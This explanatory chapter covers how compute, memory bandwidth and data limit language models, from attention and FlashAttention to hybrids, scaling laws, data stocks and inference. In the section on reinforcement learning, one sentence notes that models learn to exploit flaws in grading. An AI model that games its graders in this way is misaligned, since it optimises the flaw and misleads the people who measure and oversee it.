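Attention does less arithmetic than recurrence when a text has fewer tokens than each token's vector has entries, which is true of most sentences. For a text of 100,000 tokens, attention does almost 200 times as much arithmetic as recurrence. Zhang and colleagues call attention prohibitively slow for very long sequences.

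The comparison makes the transformer look more efficient on short texts than it was, because it covers only the attention step. A full transformer layer also multiplies each token by the query, key, value and output matrices, and then by two further matrices. With the 2017 dimensions, this takes about 3.2 million multiply-and-add steps per token for a 50-token sentence. An LSTM, the standard recurrent layer of the time, takes about 2.1 million at the same width. The transformer therefore did about 50% more arithmetic, but its advantage was that a GPU could do this arithmetic in parallel.

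"Attention Is All You Need" compared the transformer with GNMT, Google's recurrent system, and ConvS2S, a convolutional one, on translation. It reported BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training cost (10¹⁸ FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Training cost (10¹⁸ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 23 | 39.9 | 140 |
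| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 150 |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The base model trained for 12 hours and the big one for three and a half days, on a single machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. With the same estimated training compute as GNMT, the big transformer scored almost four points higher on German. On French it beat GNMT with a sixth of the compute, although the base model did worse than both older systems. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and the speed each could sustain, so a GPU waiting for the next step of a recurrent network added as much to the estimate as one that was calculating.

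Parallel arithmetic doesn't explain the whole gain, since ConvS2S also processed all positions at once but scored three points lower than the big transformer on German translation. The short path between distant words may account for some of the difference. Vaswani and colleagues also trained a transformer to analyse the grammar of sentences, and with only about 40,000 examples it scored 91.3, against 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network trained on the same data. Faster processing would have mattered little on a dataset that small.

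### The return of the n² table

For n tokens, QKᵀ is a table of n² scores, one for each pair of tokens. It has the same form as an SVM's kernel matrix, but the matrices that produce the queries and keys are learned, whereas an ordinary kernel is fixed in advance. The table also covers only the tokens of one text, not the whole dataset, and the program can discard it afterwards. Its memory use therefore limits the length of each text but not the size of the dataset.

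The table below shows the memory needed at two bytes per number, with vectors of 512 numbers. The base model had six layers of eight heads on its input side, and each head produced its own grid of attention weights. Training programs of the time ordinarily kept all 48 grids for the backward pass.

| Tokens | Pairs | The tokens' own vectors | One table | 48 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 MB | 2 MB | 96 MB |
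| 100,000 | 10 billion | 102 MB | 20 GB | 960 GB |

For sentences of 50 tokens, like those in the translation tests, the 48 attention tables take 240 KB. A thousand tokens are no problem either, but 100,000 would need more than five B200 GPUs for the tables alone. Developers therefore have to set a maximum length, called the context window. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that the model can't use older text that falls outside this window, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size however long the text is.

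### FlashAttention

Many researchers tried to avoid the n² cost by approximating attention, for instance by computing only some of the scores. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) observed in *FlashAttention* that many of these methods saved FLOPs but no time. Standard attention wrote the table of scores to HBM, read it back to apply softmax, wrote the weights out, and read them again to average the values. These transfers took longer than the arithmetic.

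FlashAttention computes exactly the same result without storing the table in HBM. It works in blocks small enough for the GPU's on-chip memory, which on an A100 holds only 192 KB per processor but is about ten times as fast as HBM. Softmax divides by the total of a whole row, but the program never has the whole row in on-chip memory at once, so it keeps a running total and corrects the answer as it goes.

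In the example above, the first block might hold "cat" and "slept". Their terms are e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, which total 8.39, so the provisional output is (8.81, 1.19). The next block holds "it", whose term, e¹ = 2.72, raises the total to 11.11. The program multiplies the provisional output by 8.39/11.11 and adds 2.72/11.11 of the value for "it", which gives (7.14, 1.39), as before. It also tracks the largest score in each row to keep the powers of e from becoming too large for the number format.

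For the backward pass, the program recomputes the scores block by block from the queries and keys. Recomputing usually takes extra time, but here it was faster than reading the table back. In a test on GPT-2 medium, a language model from OpenAI, with 1,024 tokens per text, Dao and colleagues counted 75.2 billion FLOPs for FlashAttention and 66.6 billion for the ordinary method. Traffic to and from HBM fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. By these counts, the intensity rose from about 1.7 to 17 FLOP per byte.

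The saving for a whole training run was smaller, because attention is only part of the computation. GPT-2 small took 2.7 days to train on eight A100s, compared with 4.7 days using an optimised NVIDIA program and 9.5 days using a widely used but slower one. BERT, at 512 tokens, trained only 15 per cent faster than the previous record. With contexts four times as long, GPT-2 small still trained faster than it did with the NVIDIA program on the shorter ones, and it predicted text better. On legal documents, raising the maximum input length from 512 to 8,192 tokens improved classification by 8.5 points, though raising it to 16,384 lost some of the gain.

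FlashAttention made memory use grow in proportion to n and cut it by up to 20 times. The arithmetic and the HBM traffic still grow with n², and Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better on traffic for every size of on-chip memory. Approximate methods started to overtake FlashAttention between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A 2024 successor divides the work among the processors more evenly. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the original's typical gain over standard software at two to three times.

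### Networks with a fixed-size state

Without softmax, attention would not need the table. The output for a token would be the sum of each value times its query–key product, so the program could add up the products of values and keys first and multiply by the query last. In the example, multiplying each value by its key and adding the results gives two rows of four numbers, (22, 0, 22, 0) and (2, 20, 2, 0). Multiplying these by the query gives (44, 4), the same as 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (2, 2). The state stays at eight numbers however long the text is. Linear SVMs save memory in the same way.

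This method is linear attention. *Priming* (2026) describes it as a special case of state-space models, which also let the state change before each new token arrives. In Mamba-2, a widely used design, the update is

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ is the contribution of the new token and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. The network computes αₜ from the token itself. Gated DeltaNet, another common design, first erases part of what the state already holds under a similar key and then writes the new value.

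Some newer recurrent networks can be trained without computing each state in turn. At each token, they multiply the state by α and add u, so after three tokens the state is α₃α₂u₁ + α₃u₂ + u₃. Every α and u depends only on the layer's input, so a GPU can compute them in parallel and add the terms in any grouping. Older recurrent networks applied a nonlinear function to the state at each step, so their states can't be expanded this way.

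In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several designs on the same 100 billion tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters, the transformer averaged 55.4 per cent on a set of language tests, Mamba-2 55.7, Gated DeltaNet 55.8 and the best version of Mamba-3 57.6. With a 512-token prompt, Mamba-3 took about as long to process the prompt and write an answer as a well-optimised transformer of similar size. With a 16,384-token prompt, the transformer took seven times as long as Mamba-3 overall, although it still read the prompt faster.

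Models with fixed-size states do poorly at retrieving details from a text because the state can hold only limited information, and the model must select what to keep before it receives the question. On two tests of extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 48.9 and 58.4, while the basic Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4. The gap was small on general question answering. *Priming* calls the transformer's record of earlier tokens an eidetic memory because it retains every token exactly.

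A small state doesn't remove the memory bandwidth limit. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that Mamba does about 2.5 FLOPs per byte when it writes one token at a time, while an H100 needs about 295 to reach its peak compute speed. They therefore built a version of Mamba-3 that does up to four times the arithmetic on the same state. On an H100, each step took 15 to 25 per cent longer, and the average test score rose by 1.2 points.

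### Hybrids

Developers now often combine the two approaches, using attention in some layers and a fixed-size state in the rest. In Lahoti's experiments, a network with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5 and 65.9 on the two extraction tests, better than the pure transformer.

The most careful large comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. It starts from the recipe for Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and puts Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of the layers. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. After a further stage of training, it led in every broad category of test but only tied on two of the held-out tests, one of programming and one of mathematics.

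On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. With another method of extending the context, the hybrid reached 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 led by about three points. The layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced had attended only to the latest 4,096 tokens, so at long range the hybrid beat a transformer whose attention was already limited in some layers. For 32,768 tokens, a full-attention layer stores 512 MB of keys and values (its share of the KV cache), while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MB.

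The two kinds of layer are good at different things. Li and Merrill (2026) compared the two Olmo models word by word in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*. The hybrid gave the correct next word a probability about 4 per cent higher when it was a noun, verb or other content word, and about 2 per cent higher when it was a function word such as "the" or "of". This lead almost disappeared when the text repeated an earlier phrase. In constructed tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing an open bracket.

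Theory predicts some of this. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow arbitrarily long chains of updates, such as a program that repeatedly swaps the values of its variables. The version of Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid can, but its state is too small to copy arbitrary text. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of the two can solve problems that neither can solve alone, such as following the swaps and then looking up the item at the resulting position in a long list.

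*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 58 model releases. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to September. The paper's definition of a hybrid includes models that only mix different forms of attention, so the share with a recurrent state is lower. Of the eleven leading open-weight models it examined, five have layers with a recurrent state. One of these is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a recurrent state in three quarters of its layers. All eleven keep some form of attention that can look up individual tokens.

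MiniMax, a Chinese company, went from a hybrid back to full attention. It then moved to a model in which most layers use sparse attention, which consults only selected tokens. Developers can also convert a trained transformer into a hybrid. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats the conversion as a choice of which layers should keep full attention, followed by more training to recover the lost performance.

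### How well the transformer fits the alternation

The transformer's success supports Smola's idea that methods win by using whatever resource is plentiful. GPUs offered more parallel arithmetic than recurrent networks could use, and the transformer did more arithmetic per token in less time. The ratios of arithmetic to memory that Zhang and colleagues tabulate do not show this advantage, because it came from how much of the work could run at the same time. A recurrent network and a transformer could train on the same GPU, with the same FLOP/s and memory, but only the transformer would keep it busy with a small batch.

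Recurrent networks needed little memory to run but large batches to train efficiently, so memory capacity was already holding them back in 2017. Their replacement was not a shift from a memory-hungry method to a compute-hungry one, either. The transformer relieved the memory limit for short texts but met its own limit when people wanted to use longer ones. The base model's 48 tables grew from 240 KB to 960 GB because the text became 2,000 times longer, and they would have grown as much even if memory chips had kept pace with processors.

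FlashAttention avoided storing the attention matrix by recomputing its entries when needed, as SMO had done with the kernel matrix in 1998. Recomputing saved memory in SMO but made each step much slower. In FlashAttention it saved both memory and time, because by 2022 a GPU could recompute a number on the chip faster than it could fetch it from HBM.

Saving memory on long inputs is one reason for the partial return of recurrence since 2024, but Merrill and colleagues argue that hybrids do more than reduce the memory needed to run a model. Their hybrid did best on the number of training tokens needed to reach a given score, a measure unrelated to memory use. If that result holds for larger models, hybrids would be worth building even on machines with memory to spare.

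## Is training now limited by compute, data or memory?

Even when a transformer keeps its GPUs busy, the developer still has to choose how large a model to train and on how much text. The same number of FLOPs can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. Researchers make this choice using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, amount of training data and training compute.

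Language-model researchers measure the error as loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in a test text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3 per cent for the correct token.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss falls as a power of each of model size, dataset size and training compute, provided the other two do not limit performance.

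| What limits the model | Loss is proportional to | Effect of doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, N | 1/N^0.076 | 5% lower loss |
| Training tokens, D | 1/D^0.095 | 6% lower loss |
| Training compute, C | 1/C^0.050 | 3% lower loss |

Memory capacity often limits how many parameters a model can have. For models above a billion parameters, Kaplan's team had to replace Adam with Adafactor, a training method that needs less memory.

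The formulas also implied that as the compute budget C grows, model size should grow as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Developers' choices roughly matched this rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and MT-NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, 530 billion, yet all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

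Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models at DeepMind. They found that model size and data should grow equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters. Training programs normally shrink the corrections towards the end of a run so that the parameters can settle. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all runs and taken losses from partway through, when the corrections were still large, so the losses they recorded for training on less text were higher than necessary. Many of the Kaplan team's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

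One of Hoffmann's three methods fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from seeing too little text. The formula splits the error much as Bottou and Bousquet did in 2007.

Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and a developer with a fixed compute budget C can only raise the parameter count N by lowering the token count D. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, the best ratio is D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which is the same number of tokens per parameter at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the measured exponents are nearly equal. With α at 0.35 and B 2.85 times A, the ratio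 is about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb.

Hoffmann's team tested the idea with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much compute as training Gopher, but it had a quarter of the parameters and used more than four times the text. It scored 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exam questions against Gopher's 60.0, and did worse than Gopher on only 4 of 62 tasks in another collection. The comparison rests on only two large training runs. Chinchilla's larger dataset may also have contained more of the test material, but leaked questions alone can't easily explain so wide a lead on so many tasks.

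Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with ten times the compute needs 5.4 times the memory for parameters and 1.9 times the text, compared with 3.2 times as much of each under Hoffmann's newer rule. After 2022, developers therefore needed less memory than they had expected, and more data.

### How much text does a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs need?

If D = 20N, then C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N ≈ √(C/120). For C = 10²⁵, that gives 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's projections for a 280-billion-parameter model are close, at 5.9 or 6.8 trillion tokens depending on the fit.

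*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

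Much of this text is spam, duplicates or otherwise useless. Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough for training. They then raised the total because a model can learn something from training on the same text again. Their final estimate was equivalent to about 300 trillion fresh tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The table compares that stock with the number of tokens required by the 20-token rule.

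| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens needed | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 2% |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 61% |

A training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, 2,700 times as large as the first example, would use the whole stock. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, the low end of the interval, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs would use it all.

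Developers often use far more text than the rule suggests, because the rule minimises only the cost of training. A company with millions of users also pays to run the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly ten times what the 20-token rule would use for the same compute.

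Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest training datasets, about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If the trend continued, developers would use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) explain that text may run short because the compute developers use for pre-training grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3 per cent. Under the 20-token rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text.

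### Buying data with arithmetic

A developer who runs short of text can train on it more than once. Villalobos and colleagues report that Niklas Muennighoff's group measured the effect in 2023 and found that repeating the data, or adding computer code, could make up for having up to 75 per cent less text. The maximum gain from repetition was equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much text, but reaching the upper figure would take a very large number of passes. Villalobos's group assumed a maximum of five passes.

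Kim's team at Stanford trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the usual training recipe, a model of 300 million parameters improved for a number of passes and then got worse because it overfitted, whereas Muennighoff's formula predicts that the loss keeps falling with every pass, only more and more slowly. Larger models did not help much, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's group knew of such cases and left most of them out when fitting the formula.

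The remedy was an old one. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which discourages a model from relying on quirks of its examples. Developers of language models usually set it to 0.1, and Kim's largest models needed about 3.2. With that change the loss fell steadily as the model grew:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. The formula implies that no single model could get below 3.43 on this text, however large. But three separately trained models of 300 million parameters, with their predictions averaged, already did better than that. With an unlimited number of such models, and settings tuned for the purpose, the estimated loss was 3.27.

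The best recipe increased both the number of models and their size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it, even with unlimited compute. They also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, which kept 83 per cent of the improvement without the need to run all eight.

Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight passes takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The 20-token rule would pair the same text with a model of only 10 million parameters, which would take about a thousandth of the compute to train.

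The research company Q Labs has turned this exchange into a competition called the Slowrun. Contestants train on a fixed 100 million tokens of text and try to reach the lowest loss, whereas in the NanoGPT speedrun the goal is to reach a set loss in the least time. According to Q Labs, one track allows an hour on a server with eight H100 GPUs, and the baseline takes 47 minutes and costs about $12. Other tracks allow 15 minutes, two hours, or nearly unlimited time and hardware.

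qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) reported that a group of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on a billion. The group had 3,600 times as many parameters per token as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends.

These experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the text in a large training run. Kim and colleagues expect the savings in text to persist at larger scales, but this is an extrapolation. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs could not pay for a thousand times more arithmetic, and would not need to, since enough fresh text exists. The techniques are more useful today in subjects where good text is scarce. When Kim's team gave an existing model further training on mathematical text, repeated passes and averaging over 4 billion tokens beat a single pass over 73 billion.

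### Where training memory goes

Adam needs 16 to 18 bytes of memory per parameter. Four hold a precise copy of the parameter, and eight hold two running averages, one of past corrections and one of their squares. Two more hold a rounded copy for the arithmetic, and two or four hold the latest correction. The precise copy is necessary because the 16-bit numbers used for the arithmetic keep only two or three significant digits, so most corrections would be lost in rounding. LeCun's ANNA chip was unsuitable for training because its coarse weights caused the same problem. Hoffmann's team also did its arithmetic in 16 bits and stored a 32-bit copy of the parameters.

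At 18 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take 1.26 TB, the memory of seven B200s. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass will need. Chinchilla has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers. A layer of this type produces about 14 lists of that length per token, so at two bytes per number, a text of 2,048 tokens requires about 38 GB for activations.

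Activation checkpointing reduces this memory use by doing more arithmetic. The program stores only the input of each layer, which takes 2.7 GB in this example. During the backward pass, it recomputes the activations inside one layer at a time, which takes another 0.5 GB. Memory for activations falls to a twelfth. Total arithmetic rises by a third, because the program does the forward pass twice and the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

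Sharding, or spreading the model over several chips, reduces the memory each chip needs but adds communication between chips. Training Chinchilla on 128 B200s, for example, would take about a month at 80 per cent of peak speed. Each step covers 1.5 million tokens and needs 2.7 seconds of arithmetic. The parameters and running averages take up 1.26 TB, too much for one chip, so each chip stores a 128th of them, about 10 GB. But every chip needs all 70 billion parameters in turn for the arithmetic. Fetching them at two bytes each means moving 140 GB, and sending back the corrections moves another 140 GB. Over a 400-gigabit network link between servers, which carries 0.05 TB/s, this takes 5.6 seconds, about twice as long as the arithmetic.

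Engineers reduce that traffic by splitting each matrix among the eight chips in a server. Each chip then needs only an eighth of the parameters, and the traffic between servers takes 0.7 seconds. However, the eight chips have to combine their partial results in every layer, which adds roughly one second over the faster links inside the server. Chips can do much of this communication while they calculate. Engineers can also give different layers to different servers, which then pass on only the tokens' vectors, but some chips wait at the start and end of each batch.

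With enough chips, memory capacity is no longer the main limit. A run of 10²⁵ FLOPs by the 20-token rule needs 5.2 TB for parameters, corrections and running averages, which fits on 29 B200s. Finishing the run in 90 days at 80 per cent of peak speed takes about 710. Compute grows with the square of model size, while this memory grows only in proportion to it, so the gap between the two chip counts widens as runs get larger. Memory is still the first limit for a single B200 working for months, as the earlier example showed, but a large company is limited first by time or the number of chips.

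### Learning without new text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses large amounts of text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model writes most of its own training text in this stage. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, shows how much this stage can add. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's own version of a score that combines many tests.

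| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different texts, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Claude's. But within each company, the index rose by 10 to 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages after pretraining.

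Reinforcement learning doesn't need new text, but it does need tasks that can be graded reliably. A flaw in the grading teaches the model to exploit that flaw. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, and a mistake in one of them can make misbehaviour worse. Good tasks could therefore become as scarce as good text. The model generates its attempts at these tasks by decoding, so part of training is now often limited by memory bandwidth.

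Developers also use models to write pretraining text for other models. This synthetic data works best where a program can check it, as with code or formal proofs. Without a check, a new model can learn the old one's mistakes. Developers are also using compute to get more data, and generating a trillion tokens occupies many GPUs before training begins.

Progress in pretraining has sped up after years of slow improvement. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR, fitted trends to OpenAI's published figures. The logarithmic loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss was measured on a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz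 doubts that explanation.

If the bend is real, it counts against the idea that a shortage of text had ended progress in pretraining. Public text cannot have grown much faster in 2026 than before, so the improvement must come from larger models, better methods, or private and synthetic data.

### Smaller runs, better methods

Outsiders have long had to guess how much compute the leading companies use. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He wrote that public estimates had usually been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

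The figure includes reinforcement learning. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

A model within that limit needs at most 18 trillion tokens under the 20-token rule, or 6 per cent of the estimated stock. Using 100 tokens per parameter to get a smaller and cheaper model would take about 41 trillion, or 14 per cent. So the amount of public text probably did not limit these models, although the amount of good text on a particular subject may have.

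Kaplan's claim about algorithms agrees with an earlier outside estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOPs) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA families, in which the methods stay the same. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Reaching a fixed capability therefore took e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, less compute each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOPs one year would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next.

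The estimate is rough because the yearly gain could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which LLaMA family is used to set k. Ho and colleagues also excluded models trained on the outputs of larger ones, because the compute used to produce those outputs is not counted in the final run. Better training data raises b just as a better algorithm does, so we can't tell from the sixfold figure how much each contributed.

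Some methods are worthwhile only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10 per cent of the compute in a small run and 75 per cent in a large one. Developers might never have found such a method worthwhile without the hardware for large runs, so more compute and better algorithms are not independent causes of progress.

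Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. A company can therefore be compute-limited even if none of its final training runs is especially large, because more chips would let it test more ideas and find better methods sooner.

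## Why is running a language model limited by memory?

A company trains a model once but runs it for every user question and every attempt at a task in reinforcement learning. Each answer takes very little arithmetic compared with training. The slow part is usually reading the model's weights from memory, which the chip has to do again for every token of the answer.

### Prefill and decode

Prefill, which processes the prompt, and decode, which generates the answer, load a chip very differently. During prefill, the chip reads each parameter matrix from memory once for the whole prompt, so a B200 is compute-limited if the prompt has more than roughly 300 tokens.

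In decode, the model must choose each token before it can start on the next, because each token becomes part of the next one's input. For a single user, the chip therefore does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it fetches. With 16-bit parameters that is two FLOPs for two bytes, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, which rises to 2 with 8-bit parameters.

Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a model with a billion parameters on an RTX 4090. The card can do the two billion FLOPs needed for one token in 12 microseconds. But it must also read the model's 2 GB of parameters for each token, which takes 2.2 milliseconds at the 0.9 TB/s the card achieves in practice, about 180 times as long. The card can therefore generate at most 450 tokens per second for one user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Caches on such a chip don't help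 much because they hold only about 0.1 GB.

A more expensive GPU has more memory bandwidth, but it also has room for a larger model. The H100, B200, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 all need about 20 milliseconds to read their whole memory once. If a model fills the card and uses all its parameters for every token, one user gets 40 to 55 tokens per second on any of the four.

Memory bandwidth is scarce partly because of chip geometry. Arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, while the connections to memory leave along its edges. Doubling the length of each side makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only twice as many connections. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect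 the gap to keep growing, although for 16-bit arithmetic it narrowed slightly between the H100 and the B200.

### The KV cache

To write each new token, attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change, so the program stores them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key–value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

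The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value for each token. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each layer has 8 key–value heads, and each key and each value is 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 131 KB for each token, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens needs 0.5 GB. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 17.2 GB, more than the 16 GB its parameters take.

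For each new token the chip reads the parameters, W bytes, and the conversation's KV cache, K bytes. At a bandwidth of β bytes per second this takes at least (W + K)/β seconds, so for one user

tokens per second ≤ β / (W + K)

On a B200, Llama 3.1 8B can write at most 500 tokens per second at the start of a conversation and about 240 near the conversation's maximum length. The chip could process a 4,000-token prompt in about 28 milliseconds at its peak speed, but writing an answer of the same length would take at least 8 seconds.

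Formulas can predict decoding speed quite accurately. *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models the hardware limits on decoding in more detail, and its predictions for existing hardware were off by 7.6 per cent on average.

### Serving many users at once

Companies batch the requests of many users. The chip reads the parameters once per step and produces one token for each of B users. If a token takes F FLOPs and the chip's peak is P, the time for a step is at least the larger of

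(W + B × K)/β and B × F/P

Every user has a different KV cache, so the bytes read grow with B. Without the cache, the intensity would grow in proportion to B, and decoding would become compute-limited once B reached the ridge point. The table applies the formula to Llama 3.1 8B on one B200, with 4,000 tokens in each conversation.

| Users | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Time needed for arithmetic, as share of step |
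|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 GB | 2.1 ms | 484 | 484 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 20.2 GB | 2.5 ms | 396 | 3,170 | 2% |
| 32 | 32.8 GB | 4.1 ms | 244 | 7,810 | 6% |
| 300 | 173 GB | 21.7 ms | 46 | 13,850 | 10% |

With 300 users the GPU generates 29 times as many tokens as with one, but the arithmetic still needs only a tenth of the time. Adding more users would hardly raise that fraction, because each token requires 66 microseconds to read its user's cache and 7 microseconds of arithmetic, whatever the batch size. The GPU also has little memory left, since the caches and parameters take up 173 of its 180 GB.

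The two times are equal when the cache is F divided by the ridge point, which for this model is 57 MB, or about 430 tokens of conversation. Beyond that length, Llama 3.1 8B is bandwidth-limited on a B200 at any batch size. These figures leave out the arithmetic of attention, which adds only about four FLOPs per byte of cache.

Batch size also affects prices. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* (2026), the host asked Pope, a former designer of Google's TPUs who now runs a chip startup, why AI companies charge about six times as much for answers that arrive 2.5 times as fast. Pope attributed this mainly to smaller batches, in which each user waits less for a step but fewer users share the cost of reading the parameters. In the table, going from 32 users to 8 makes each answer 1.6 times as fast and each token 2.5 times as expensive.

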